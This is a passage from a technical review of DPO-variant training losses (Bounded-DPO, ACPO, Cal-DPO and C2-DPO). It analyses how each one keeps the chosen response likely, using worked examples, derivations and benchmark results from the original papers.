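This makes Bounded-DPO closely similar to DPO+NLL. Once $s$ is small, the loss only pushes up the chosen response, and it does so fairly strongly. With β = 0.1, the weight on the chosen response starts at 0.05. It falls to 0.005, Iterative RPO's likelihood weight for a 200-token response, only after the chosen response's log-probability has risen by about 29 nats. Like the likelihood term, Bounded-DPO probably tends to make the model copy unwanted features of the chosen text, though nobody seems to have tested this.

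### Loss maps and the toy task

Cho and colleagues mapped the losses for reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Bounded-DPO's loss is lowest in the corner where the chosen response has probability 1 and the rejected response has probability 0, whereas the DPO and DPO-Positive losses are lowest along a whole edge. The DPO+NLL map looks similar to Bounded-DPO's when α is 1.

Under DPO-Positive, a large enough cut in the rejected probability makes up for halving the chosen probability from 0.4 to 0.2. Under Bounded-DPO with λ = 0.5, a chosen probability of 0.2 is exactly the floor, so no cut in the rejected probability brings the loss below its starting value.

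In the toy task from the previous section, two of the four responses to each prompt were unseen. The table gives the final probability of the chosen response, then the combined probability of the two unseen ones, using figures that Cho and colleagues published.

| | First prompt | Second prompt | Third prompt | Fourth prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.29 / 0.51 | 0.26 / 0.54 | 0.26 / 0.54 | 0.25 / 0.55 |
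| DPO | 0.91 / 0.09 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.12 / 0.88 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.27 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.34 | 0.29 / 0.71 |
| DPO+NLL | 0.82 / 0.17 | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.90 / 0.09 |
| Bounded-DPO | 0.79 / 0.19 | 0.51 / 0.47 | 0.96 / 0.03 | 0.81 / 0.19 |

On the first prompt, DPO gave the chosen response more probability than Bounded-DPO did. The collapse to zero described in the previous section seems to have happened on the second prompt, where the probability of a single unseen response rose from 0.28 to 0.93 under DPO but only to 0.29 under Bounded-DPO.

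That unseen response was the third of the four, which was also the chosen response on the first prompt. Its probability also rose sharply on the fourth prompt, where it was again unseen. The small network probably applied what it learned on the first prompt to the others through its shared parameters, an interaction that the single-pair theorems leave out. Bounded-DPO was less affected than DPO, though it left nearly half the probability on unseen responses to the second prompt. DPO+NLL did about as well as Bounded-DPO on all four prompts, so the toy task favours both methods over DPO but doesn't show which of the two is better.

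### The small language model

The methods did differ in the 100-epoch test on Qwen 0.5B. Under Bounded-DPO the chosen responses became more likely, as the weights above would predict, although the loss has no negative log-likelihood term for them. The rejected responses became less likely, and both changes were smaller than under DPO+NLL. The KL divergence from the reference model was 177, the lowest of the four methods. The trained model solved $X^2+3=12$, finding 3 and −3 despite a slip in its working. The reference model had also solved the equation, so on this problem Bounded-DPO kept an ability that the other three methods damaged.

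Cho and colleagues also tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses, which stayed stable under Bounded-DPO and declined under DPO. They interpreted the decline as a shift toward unseen responses, but the measurement can't show that directly. The combined log-probability was around −200 or lower, so almost all of the model's probability was on other texts from the beginning. The sum also mostly reflects whichever response is more likely, usually the chosen one, so its curve adds little to the chosen response's curve.

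### Choosing λ

λ sets the limit on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the most that the rejected response can contribute to the gap, which is also the most that the chosen response can lose in the single-pair case. The scores are for Qwen 0.5B on IFEval and GSM8K.

| λ | Limit (nats) | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 24.7 | 29.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 25.4 | 29.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 27.2 | 29.9 |
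| 0.7 | 1.2 | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 25.9 | 29.7 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 25.9 | – |
| 0.99999 | 11.5 | 25.6 | – |
| 1 (DPO) | none | 25.3 | 27.5 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that Bounded-DPO beats DPO at every λ they tried, but at λ = 0.1 it scores 0.6 points below DPO on IFEval. They also conclude that 0.5 is a good default, which is reasonable but weakly supported. Each score comes from one training run, and the sampling error is nearly 2 points on IFEval's 541 prompts and a little over 1 point on GSM8K. The GSM8K scores barely change from λ = 0.1 to 0.9.

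They were surprised that λ = 0.9 scored 2.2 points above DPO on GSM8K, because the two losses become identical as λ approaches 1. The limits in the second column may explain the gain. At λ = 0.9 the rejected response can contribute at most 2.3 nats, whereas in ordinary DPO runs its log-probability often falls by tens of nats. Even at λ = 0.99999 the loss stops counting the fall at 11.5 nats, so training with λ very close to 1 can still differ quite a lot from DPO. When tuning λ, it is therefore better to space the values by their limits in nats than evenly between 0 and 1.

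### ACPO: scaling the rejected reward in vision-language models

Asymmetric Constrained Preference Optimization (ACPO), which appeared in March 2026, also weakens the rejected response's influence, but by scaling the reward instead of capping it. Its developers work on models that answer questions about images. They argue that displacement is especially harmful there because, when answers grounded in the image become less likely, the model falls back on what usually follows in text and describes things that aren't in the picture.

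With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards, the loss for a pair is

$$L_{\text{ACPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_w-\hat\alpha\,r_l\big).$$

This is DPO-Shift's loss, except that ACPO recomputes the factor $\hat\alpha$ for every batch from the current gaps between rewards and a target that depends on response length. ACPO treats $\hat\alpha$ as a constant when computing gradients and keeps it between 0.3 and 0.95. When $\hat\alpha=1$, the loss is the same as DPO's.

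The push on the rejected response is $\hat\alpha$ times the push on the chosen one. In the toy pair, the chosen response rises only if $\hat\alpha$ is below 0.8, so ACPO's range includes values too high to reverse the fall. Scaling doesn't remove the loophole either. With $\hat\alpha=0.5$, the loss is 0.387 in state A and 0.576 in state B, but a model in state B can match state A's loss by lowering the rejected log-ratio from −15 to −25.

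The developers trained InternVL3 models with 14 and 8 billion parameters for one epoch with β = 0.1 and kept the part that processes images frozen. Under DPO, the average chosen reward rose early, then dropped after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while the rejected reward ended near −25. Under ACPO, the chosen reward levelled off near +10 and the rejected reward ended near −20. DPO-Shift raised the chosen reward about half as much as ACPO did, and IPO's rewards hardly moved.

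These values probably leave out β. With β included, a margin of 27 would make $\sigma(-m)$ about $2\times10^{-12}$, and training would have almost stopped long before the margin grew that large. If the values are log-ratios in nats, DPO's chosen responses ended slightly more likely on average than under the reference model, after losing most of an earlier gain. A DPO-Positive penalty would therefore have had little effect on an average response here.

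ACPO's developers say that it holds the chosen reward steady while most of the optimisation acts on the rejected reward. The rejected response does account for about two thirds of ACPO's margin, but for over 90% of DPO's. So ACPO moved some of the learning from the rejected response to the chosen one, as its loss would suggest.

The next table gives scores out of 100 on three benchmarks. POPE checks whether a model reports objects that are not in the image, RealWorldQA tests spatial understanding, and the English part of OCRBench v2 tests reading text in images.

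| | Starting model | DPO | DPO-Shift | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, 14B | 88.5 | 86.9 | 89.0 | 89.2 |
| POPE, 8B | 88.8 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 89.3 |
| RealWorldQA, 14B | 69.0 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| RealWorldQA, 8B | 71.2 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 71.4 |
| OCRBench v2 (English), 14B | 45.6 | 47.9 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| OCRBench v2 (English), 8B | 46.4 | 46.2 | 46.1 | 48.0 |

On POPE, ACPO mostly avoided the damage that DPO caused, and it improved on the starting model by less than 1 point. It gained more on MM-IFEval, a test of following instructions about images, where it raised the 14B model's score from 48.0 to 57.0, compared with 50.0 for DPO. The developers report that the improvements over DPO on the main hallucination tests are statistically significant (p < 0.01).

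Removing the scaling lowered the 14B model's POPE score to 86.9, the same as DPO's, but did not change its score of 83.0 on MMBench, a general test. Replacing the length-dependent target with a fixed one lowered the POPE score to 88.5 and the MMBench score to 80.8. Both parts therefore seem to contribute, though to different abilities.

Two other measurements are weaker evidence. The model's attention to the image was on average 4.66 percentage points higher for ACPO's answers than for DPO's, but attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses. Google's Gemini, acting as a judge, preferred ACPO's answers to those of every other method. It graded them partly by how closely they matched the human-annotated chosen responses, which favours any method that keeps those responses likely.

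It is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from adjusting the factor batch by batch. The comparison used DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.95, which reduces the push on the rejected response by only 5%, whereas ACPO could reduce it by up to 70%. A fixed factor of 0.5 or 0.7 might have done as well, but the developers do not report results for one. They also trained on a private preference dataset, so other groups can't repeat the comparison on the same pairs.

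## Cal-DPO: a target level for each reward

Bounded-DPO and ACPO weaken the rejected response's influence but do not set how far either response should move. Cal-DPO gives each response a target log-ratio and penalises the squared difference between the actual log-ratio and the target. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) call this calibration because it is meant to put the implicit rewards on the same scale as the true ones.

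### The loss and its targets

For one pair, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big)+\Big(\rho(y_w)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\rho(y_l)+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the DPO loss without β, which is the same as DPO with β = 1. β appears only in the targets.

The targets come from the RLHF solution in the first section, where the reward equals $\beta\rho(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$. Xiao and colleagues drop the $Z(x)$ term and call a model calibrated when $\rho(y)=r(x,y)/\beta$. If the true rewards are known, they can be used directly as $r$. Preference data contain no rewards, so Xiao and colleagues set $r$ to 1/2 for every chosen response and −1/2 for every rejected one.

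Every pair therefore has the same targets, whether the judge found the two responses nearly tied or one clearly better. A reward difference of 1 means that a Bradley–Terry judge prefers the chosen response 73% of the time. But the DPO term leaves out β, so at β = 0.1 it gives the same difference a preference probability of 99.995%. The two parts of the loss thus imply different preference strengths, and in practice the squared terms determine the reward difference the model learns, as the running example shows.

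### The running example

At β = 0.1 the targets are +5 and −5 nats, which equal the log-ratios of state A. The last column shows a new state in which the chosen response has gained 10 nats.

| | Start | State A | State B | State B, rejected lower | Chosen higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-ratio (nats) | 0 | +5 | −5 | −5 | +10 |
| Rejected log-ratio (nats) | 0 | −5 | −15 | −40 | −5 |
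| DPO term | 0.693 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Squared error, chosen | 25 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Squared error, rejected | 25 | 0 | 100 | 1,225 | 0 |
| Upward push on chosen | 10.5 | about 0 | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Downward push on rejected | 10.5 | about 0 | −20 | −70 | 0 |

State B has a loss of 200, four times that of the untrained model. Pushing the rejected response further down lowered state B's loss under DPO-Positive, but here it raises the loss greatly, because the rejected response has its own target and training pulls it back up when it falls below that target.

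The last column shows a drawback of target levels. The chosen response is more likely than in state A and the rejected one is just as unlikely, yet the loss is 25 and training lowers the chosen response's likelihood. A likelihood term would keep raising it.

The DPO term contributes little in any of these states. It supplies 0.5 of the total push of 10.5 at the start and almost nothing by a gap of 10 nats.

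### A squared margin loss plus a penalty on the sum

The two squared errors can be rearranged into a form that is easier to interpret. Write $d$ for the gap $\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)$ and $s$ for the sum $\rho(y_w)+\rho(y_l)$. Then

$$\Big(\rho(y_w)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\rho(y_l)+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2=\frac12\Big(d-\frac1\beta\Big)^2+\frac12 s^2.$$

The first part depends only on the gap. Up to a constant factor, it is the IPO loss as *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) writes it, and it pulls the gap towards 1/β. That paper treats DPO, IPO and the hinge loss as choices of one function applied to the gap. The loss differs between the two states only in the term $\frac12 s^2$, which is 0 in state A and 200 in state B.

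Cal-DPO is roughly IPO plus a penalty on the sum of the two log-ratios, which anchors the likelihoods. The weights on the IPO term and the penalty are fixed, so β determines how much the penalty matters.

### How firmly the loss holds the chosen response

Xiao and colleagues searched five values of β, from 0.001 to 0.1, and say they used 0.001 in their experiments. That value sets the targets at +500 and −500 nats.

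The next table shows the effect. Its last column gives the lowest level that the chosen log-ratio can reach, based on Cho and colleagues' single-pair argument for Bounded-DPO.

| β | Targets (nats) | Squared error at the start | Push from the squared terms relative to the DPO term, at the start | Lowest chosen log-ratio for a single pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±5 | 50 | 20 times | −2.1 |
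| 0.01 | ±50 | 5,000 | 200 times | −21 |
| 0.003 | ±167 | 56,000 | 667 times | −69 |
| 0.002 | ±250 | 125,000 | 1,000 times | −104 |
| 0.001 | ±500 | 500,000 | 2,000 times | −207 |

The floor is fairly tight at β = 0.1 but useless at β = 0.001, where it allows a fall of 207 nats, far more than any displacement reported as a problem. With many pairs the floor is lower still, for the reasons given in the previous section.

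At the start of training, the squared terms push the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight, so the first step on a pair points in the same direction as a DPO step. The anchor changes the direction only once the log-ratios have moved a sizeable part of the way to their targets. In state B at β = 0.001, the upward push on the chosen response is 1,010 and the downward push on the rejected one is 970, a ratio of only 1.04.

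In the toy pair from the first section, the chosen response's log-probability rises only when that ratio exceeds 1.25. With small steps and fixed gradients, it first falls by about 0.1 nats at β = 0.1 and then recovers. At β = 0.001 it falls by about 13 nats and starts to recover only after the rejected response has lost about 90. Both eventually move toward their targets, which is better than DPO does on this pair, but the protection comes late.

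A target of +500 may also be unreachable. The running example's chosen response starts at a log-probability of −100, so it can gain at most 100 nats. Training would keep pushing it up with a weight of at least 800, however likely it became. A small β therefore removes the limit on the chosen response that appears at β = 0.1, along with most of the floor.

### One target for every length

The targets are totals for the whole response. The table gives the typical token probability at each target for β = 0.1. It assumes that the reference model assigns an average log-probability of −1 nat per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.368.

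| Response length | Chosen, at +5 nats | Rejected, at −5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.607 | 0.223 |
| 100 tokens | 0.387 | 0.350 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.370 | 0.366 |

A ten-token answer needs a large change per token to reach its target, while a thousand-token essay needs only a tiny one. Drift affects long responses more, because the loss per token adds up. If two chosen responses each lose 0.05 nats per token, the one with 100 tokens ends up 10 nats from its target, a squared error of 100, and the one with 1,000 tokens ends up 55 nats away, a squared error of 3,025. Long responses would therefore dominate a batch even though their drift per token is equally mild.

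Setting the targets per token would remove this imbalance, although a short factual answer arguably should move more than an essay whose exact wording doesn't matter. Cal-DPO doesn't adjust for length, unlike the loss in *TELLER*.

### The missing constant

Dropping $Z(x)$ can also set targets that typical good responses cannot all reach. Suppose that half of what the reference model writes for a prompt has reward 1/2 and the other half has reward −1/2, with β = 0.1. If all the responses in the good half gained their target of 5 nats, their total probability would be $0.5\,e^5$, or about 74, which is impossible because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

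The best policy for these rewards has $\log Z(x)\approx4.31$, which lowers both targets by that amount, so good responses gain 0.69 nats of log-probability and bad ones lose 9.31. Cal-DPO's two targets average to zero, but by the identity in *From r to Q*, the average log-ratio must be negative once the model changes.

Individual training texts can still reach +5, because each starts with a tiny probability. But a model that reaches +5 on its training texts has partly memorised them, and the gain cannot fully carry over to the other good responses they represent.

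A method that trains on individually scored responses avoids the problem by learning the constant. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) fits a value for each prompt and subtracts it from the reward, and it warns that removing this value biases the update. A similar value could shift Cal-DPO's targets, but it would be a second quantity to learn, and preferences alone do not determine its level.

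### Two theorems

Xiao and colleagues support the loss with two theorems about an idealised version, in which the true reward of every response is known and the loss averages over everything the reference model might write. The practical loss follows by drawing two responses from the reference model, setting their rewards to ±1/2 and letting β approach zero. The responses in UltraFeedback, the dataset in their main experiment, come from a variety of models instead.

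The first theorem concerns the DPO-like term. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward. The theorem shows that the term has the same minimum as supervised training on responses weighted by reward, but that its gradient weights each response by

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This weight is negative for any response that the model makes more likely than the best policy would. Xiao and colleagues call this a negative gradient because it lowers the probability of poor responses, whereas supervised training gives every response a positive weight. In the three-response example from the section on pessimism, with β = 1, the supervised weights at the start are 1.32 for a, 0.80 for b and 0.48 for c. The theorem's weights are 0.32, −0.20 and −0.52.

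The two gradients are identical in the idealised setting, because the subtracted part averages to $\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)$ over all responses, and this is zero since probabilities sum to one. They differ only in training, which always estimates them from a few samples. The theorem also leaves out the calibration terms. Xiao and colleagues credit DPO, IPO and SLiC with the same property, so it cannot explain any advantage Cal-DPO has over them.

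The second theorem does concern calibration. It compares two measures of how far the model is from the best policy. The forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, is large when the model misses responses that the best policy would write. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, is large when the model writes responses that the best policy would not. RLHF minimises the reverse divergence. According to the theorem, the Cal-DPO loss is an upper bound on the reverse divergence, so lowering the loss lowers the limit on how large that divergence can be.

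The proof has a gap. It first derives a valid bound that contains a plain sum of squared errors over every possible response, then replaces that sum with an average weighted by the reference model's probabilities. The average can be far smaller because it gives almost no weight to responses that the reference model almost never writes, which the sum counts fully.

An example with two responses shows that the stated bound can fail. Suppose the reference model gives the second response a probability of one in a million, and both responses have a reward of zero. The best policy is then the reference model. A trained model that splits its probability evenly between the two responses has a reverse divergence of 6.2. Its Cal-DPO loss is about 1.2, with 0.69 from the first term and 0.48 from the calibration terms.

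This case matters most for displacement, because the model has moved half its probability to a response that the data would almost never contain. The original sum would reflect that shift, but it covers every possible text and can't be estimated from pairs sampled from the reference model. Even a correct version of the theorem would apply to the idealised loss with known rewards, and replacing those rewards with ±1/2 removes most of the justification for the bound.

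### The reward curves

The experiments are better evidence. Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7b-sft, a supervised fine-tuned 7B model, on UltraFeedback and tracked the log-ratios, which they call implicit rewards. Under both DPO and Cal-DPO, the rejected log-ratio kept falling and the gap kept growing. The chosen log-ratio fell below zero under DPO, but it stayed positive and kept rising under Cal-DPO. They saw the same pattern when they trained Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts.

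*Direct Value Optimization* (2025), a method for reasoning tasks, trains towards estimated values instead of comparing two responses. As with Cal-DPO, its chosen rewards rose steadily, while DPO's declined. Cal-DPO and Direct Value Optimization both use explicit targets, so these results are some evidence that a target helps.

It is less clear which part of Cal-DPO's loss keeps chosen responses likely. If these runs used β = 0.001, the penalty on the sum was weak at first, and most of the gradient came from the squared margin loss, which does not distinguish the two states. One possible explanation is that the squared terms give every pair nearly the same weight throughout training, whereas DPO gives less weight to a pair as its margin grows. Training on easy pairs would then keep raising the likelihood of their chosen responses for longer. A run without $\frac12 s^2$ would test this and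 needs only a one-line change.

### Benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues tested the Zephyr models on seven benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. SLiC uses a hinge loss on the margin, and CPO is contrastive preference optimization. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, BBH covers 23 hard reasoning tasks, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| | Starting model | DPO | IPO | SLiC | CPO | Cal-DPO |
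|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.13 | 21.76 | 27.14 | 33.74 | 33.06 | 34.87 |
| MATH | 2.04 | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| IFEval | 3.21 | 10.49 | 11.52 | 12.45 | 13.32 | 21.72 |
| ARC | 58.28 | 61.26 | 60.84 | 55.38 | 57.00 | 63.23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.64 | 26.73 | 25.87 | 26.52 | 27.04 | 28.38 |
| BBH | 41.09 | 43.27 | 40.59 | 42.33 | 42.05 | 43.55 |
| GPQA | 29.36 | 28.44 | 28.15 | 27.93 | 28.45 | 29.78 |

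Cal-DPO has the highest score in every row and is the only method that never scored below the starting model. On GSM8K, DPO lost 6.4 points and Cal-DPO gained 6.7. With 1,319 questions, the sampling error on a difference between two scores is about 1.8 points, so chance does not explain the 13-point gap.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to calibration, since displacement is especially harmful in maths. But SLiC, whose loss depends only on the margin, reached 33.74%, just 1.1 points behind, so a model can evidently avoid DPO's damage on GSM8K without an anchor.

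Cal-DPO's clearest gain is on IFEval, where it scores 21.72%, which is 8.4 points above the next best method and about twice DPO's 10.49%. This gain is well outside the sampling error of a little over 2 points. On MATH, Xiao and colleagues report a relative gain of 12.5% over the best baseline, but that is only 0.27 points, or about 13 problems if the test included all 5,000. The gains on MATH, BBH and GPQA are all within the noise.

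The IPO column is the closest thing to an ablation of the anchor, because Cal-DPO's squared terms are an IPO loss plus the penalty on the sum. Cal-DPO beat IPO by 7.7 points on GSM8K and 10.2 on IFEval. This suggests that the penalty helps, although the two runs may have used different target gaps. That would matter because an IPO model with a target of a few nats stays near its reference, while a Cal-DPO model with a target of 1,000 does not.

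Xiao and colleagues report the scores without error bars or repeated runs, though they say they tuned the baselines thoroughly. With GPT-4 as judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, Cal-DPO's answers were also preferred to DPO's, and Cal-DPO beat DPO-Positive and DPO+NLL on summaries and dialogue. In one published example, the DPO model's summary ended up repeating a single word until it ran out of space, while the Cal-DPO model wrote a readable one. The examples were selected, so they mainly illustrate what a failure looks like.

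### Calibrated IPO and SLiC

The squared terms can be added to any loss that depends on the margin. Xiao and colleagues added them to IPO and SLiC and trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Each calibrated version beat its original.

The calibration loss fits SLiC more naturally than it fits IPO. SLiC's hinge loss, $\max\{0,\,1-\beta d\}$, reaches zero when the gap $d$ reaches 1/β, which is the gap that the calibration targets imply. Both parts of the loss are therefore zero once both responses are at their targets. Xiao and colleagues write IPO with a target gap of 1/(2β), so the two parts of Cal-IPO have different target gaps. The total loss is lowest at a gap of 2/(3β), with the log-ratios at ±1/(3β). At β = 0.1 that is a gap of 6.7 nats, and neither squared part reaches zero. The two targets would agree if IPO were written as in *Generalized Preference Optimization*.

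Cal-IPO's improvement therefore probably comes from both the wider gap and the penalty on the sum. Running IPO with a smaller β would separate the two effects, because it would widen the gap without penalizing the sum.

### No extra settings, but a sensitive one

Xiao and colleagues present Cal-DPO as one additional line of code with no additional hyperparameters. It needs no new hyperparameter because it reuses β, which scales the rewards in DPO. In Cal-DPO, β also determines how far each response's log-probability should move from its value under the reference model, how strongly the squared terms outweigh the DPO term, and how soon the anchor takes effect.

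In Cal-DPO's own tests across four tasks, a small β usually improved results, while a β that was too large kept the model close to its reference and made it perform poorly. This fits the targets, because at β = 0.1 they let a 1,000-token response move very little from the reference. The values of β that hold the chosen response firmly in place therefore allow little learning, and the values that performed best hold it only loosely. A separate weight on $\frac12 s^2$ would let a developer set the gap and the anchor independently. C2-DPO, which first appeared as *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025), does something close to this and scored above Cal-DPO in that paper's MT-Bench comparison.

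An independent test found a much smaller benefit. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on pairs of the model's own GSM8K solutions, using 20 versions of DPO with five random seeds each. Cal-DPO averaged 52.16% on GSM8K and plain DPO 49.76%. This 2.4-point difference is at best weak evidence of a benefit, since its p-value is 0.09 and Li set a threshold of 0.0026 to allow for testing so many variants. SPPO, which Asadi and colleagues describe as Cal-DPO without the DPO term, did no worse, averaging 52.60%. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which the DPO term contributes very little.

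Li also lists Cal-DPO among three variants with pathological training, because its loss ended between 10 and 45. That range is probably harmless. At β = 0.1, the value Li gives for the main methods, an untrained model has a loss of 50.7. A loss of 45 therefore means the responses have barely started to move, and a loss of 10 means they are typically within about 2 nats of their targets. At β = 0.001, the loss would have started at 500,000. If Li used β = 0.1, the test covered a tightly anchored Cal-DPO on short maths solutions, whereas Xiao and colleagues probably got their best results with a loosely anchored version.

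## C2-DPO and token-level regularisation: limits on reward drift

Cal-DPO sets a target for each response's log-ratio. C2-DPO (final version: Asadi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) drops the targets and penalises only the sum of the two log-ratios, so the margin can grow freely as long as the chosen response gains about as much log-probability as the rejected one loses. The later N-DPO applies a similar penalty to averages over tokens. Its accompanying analysis traces much of the fall in a response's likelihood to a small share of its tokens.

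### One equation for two probabilities

Asadi and colleagues treat DPO as a classifier that predicts which response the judge preferred. DPO trains this classifier towards complete certainty. If the label is instead 1 − ε, with ε below one half, the loss has a finite best margin, at which

$$\pi(y_w\mid x)=\eta\,\pi(y_l\mid x),\qquad \eta=\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

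The equation fixes only the ratio η between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so both probabilities can rise or fall together. Suppose β = 1, ε = 1/11 and the reference probabilities are 0.02 (chosen) and 0.01 (rejected), so that η is 20. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy the equation and make both responses more likely than before. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.0002 also satisfy it, but make both less likely. (The paper's own second pair, 0.001 and 0.0002, has a ratio of only 5, which must be an error.) DPO treats the label as certain, which makes the optimal margin infinite, but developers stop training long before reaching it, so both probabilities can still rise or fall.

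C2-DPO adds a second equation:

$$\varphi(\pi(y_w\mid x))+\varphi(\pi(y_l\mid x))=\varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x))+\varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)),$$

where φ is any function that always increases or always decreases. Asadi and colleagues prove that the chosen response then ends above its reference probability and the rejected one below. The first equation implies that the chosen response has the larger ratio to its reference probability. If the rejected response had not fallen, the chosen one would have risen, and the two sides of the second equation could not balance. The same reasoning rules out a chosen response that has not risen.

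C2-DPO mainly uses φ = log, which turns the constraint into $\rho(y_w)+\rho(y_l)=0$. In the example, the chosen response's probability then rises from 0.02 to 0.063 and the rejected response's falls from 0.01 to 0.0032, each by a factor of about 3.2.

In training, a penalty with weight λ replaces the strict constraint:

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,[\rho(y_w)+\rho(y_l)]^2.$$

The penalty is λ/β² times the square of the sum of the implicit rewards. The proof does not apply to this version, because the penalty discourages violations of the constraint but does not prevent them.

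### What the constraint assumes about the reward

Asadi and colleagues interpret the loss as the original RLHF problem, solved as in DPO, with an added penalty when the implicit rewards of the two responses don't sum to about zero. When the probabilities of both responses collapse, both rewards are large and negative, so the penalty is high.

The solution of the RLHF problem from the first section shows when a zero sum is correct. Adding the equations for the two responses gives

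$$\rho(y_w)+\rho(y_l)=\frac{r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)}{\beta}-2\log Z(x).$$

The sum is zero only if the pair's average true reward equals β log Z(x), the highest value the RLHF objective can reach on that prompt. C2-DPO in effect replaces this constant, which DPO drops, with the pair's average reward.

That midpoint is usually too low. In the previous section's example, where half of the reference model's responses are good and half are bad, the best policy has log-ratios of 0.69 and −9.31, which sum to −8.62. At λ = 0.0002, the weight Asadi and colleagues used in their experiments, the penalty on this policy would be only 0.015, so the error does little harm.

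The final version adds a motivation close to Pipano and colleagues' argument for SquaredPO, which starts from a KL penalty on the compared responses alone. The usual solution gives a compared response a log-ratio of $(r(x,y)-\hat r)/\beta-1$, where $\hat r$ is the highest reward of any unseen response. At β = 0.1, a chosen response whose reward is 0.5 below $\hat r$ loses 6 nats of log-probability. This motivation has the same weakness as the argument for SquaredPO.

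### How hard the penalty pulls

The table applies the loss to the running example with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.0002. The last column shows a model with a very large but balanced gap.

| | Start | State A | State B | State B, rejected lower | Large balanced gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-ratio (nats) | 0 | +5 | −5 | −5 | +40 |
| Rejected log-ratio (nats) | 0 | −5 | −15 | −40 | −40 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | −20 | −45 | 0 |
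| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.030 | 0.0003 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Total loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.393 | 0.435 | 0.0003 |
| Upward push on chosen | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.021 | about 0 |
| Downward push on rejected | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.019 | −0.015 | about 0 |

State B can still match state A's loss if the rejected response falls by another 7 nats, compared with 4.4 under Iterative RPO and 25 under DPO-Positive. But with the chosen response at −5, the loss is lowest when the rejected response is at about −25, and lowering it further increases the loss.

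The penalty pushes both responses in the same direction, which is upwards when the sum is negative. In state B, it makes the push on the chosen response 1.85 times as strong as the push on the rejected one, and the toy pair needs only 1.25. With small steps and fixed gradients, the log-probability of the toy pair's chosen response falls by about 1.3 nats before it recovers. The chosen response in a single pair cannot fall more than about 17 nats below the reference level if the pair's loss never exceeds its starting value.

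Cal-DPO would penalise the last column heavily, since at β = 0.1 both responses are 35 nats past their targets. C2-DPO would not, because it resists only a one-sided gap. If the chosen response stays at its reference level, training stops lowering the rejected one once its log-probability has fallen by about 23 nats. Part of the protection therefore comes from slowing the rejected response's decline, as in Bounded-DPO.

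### Constraining probabilities instead of logarithms

The other constraint that Asadi and colleagues tried is φ(p) = p, which keeps the total probability of the two responses constant. The raw probabilities are too small for a computer to add reliably, so they rewrite the total as

$$\log(a+b)=\log a-\log\sigma(\log a-\log b).$$

Under this constraint, the probability of the chosen response can rise by at most the initial probability of the rejected one. The C2-DPO paper presents this as a useful guard against putting all the probability on one answer.

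The constraint works badly with long responses, however. Suppose both responses in the running example start at a log-probability of −100. The constraint would let the chosen response at most double its probability, a gain of 0.69 nats. State A raises the pair's total probability 74-fold and state B divides it by about 300, so the squared penalties (before multiplying by λ) are 18.5 and 32.4. The constraint penalises the good state more than half as much as the bad one. When the starting log-probabilities differ by even 10 nats, the total practically equals the larger probability, so the constraint holds only that response in place, and it may be the rejected one.

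### Tests of C2-DPO

Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback with four variants, pairing each constraint with either a squared or an absolute-value penalty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the answers with DPO's on 200 held-out prompts, in ten repeats. All four variants beat DPO, and the logarithmic ones did best. The logarithmic variants also beat DPO, Cal-DPO, SPPO and DPO-Positive on MT-Bench, and beat DPO when training started from OLMo 13B. On Reddit summaries with the older model GPT-J, the first version of the paper reported an advantage only when the models sampled more randomly.

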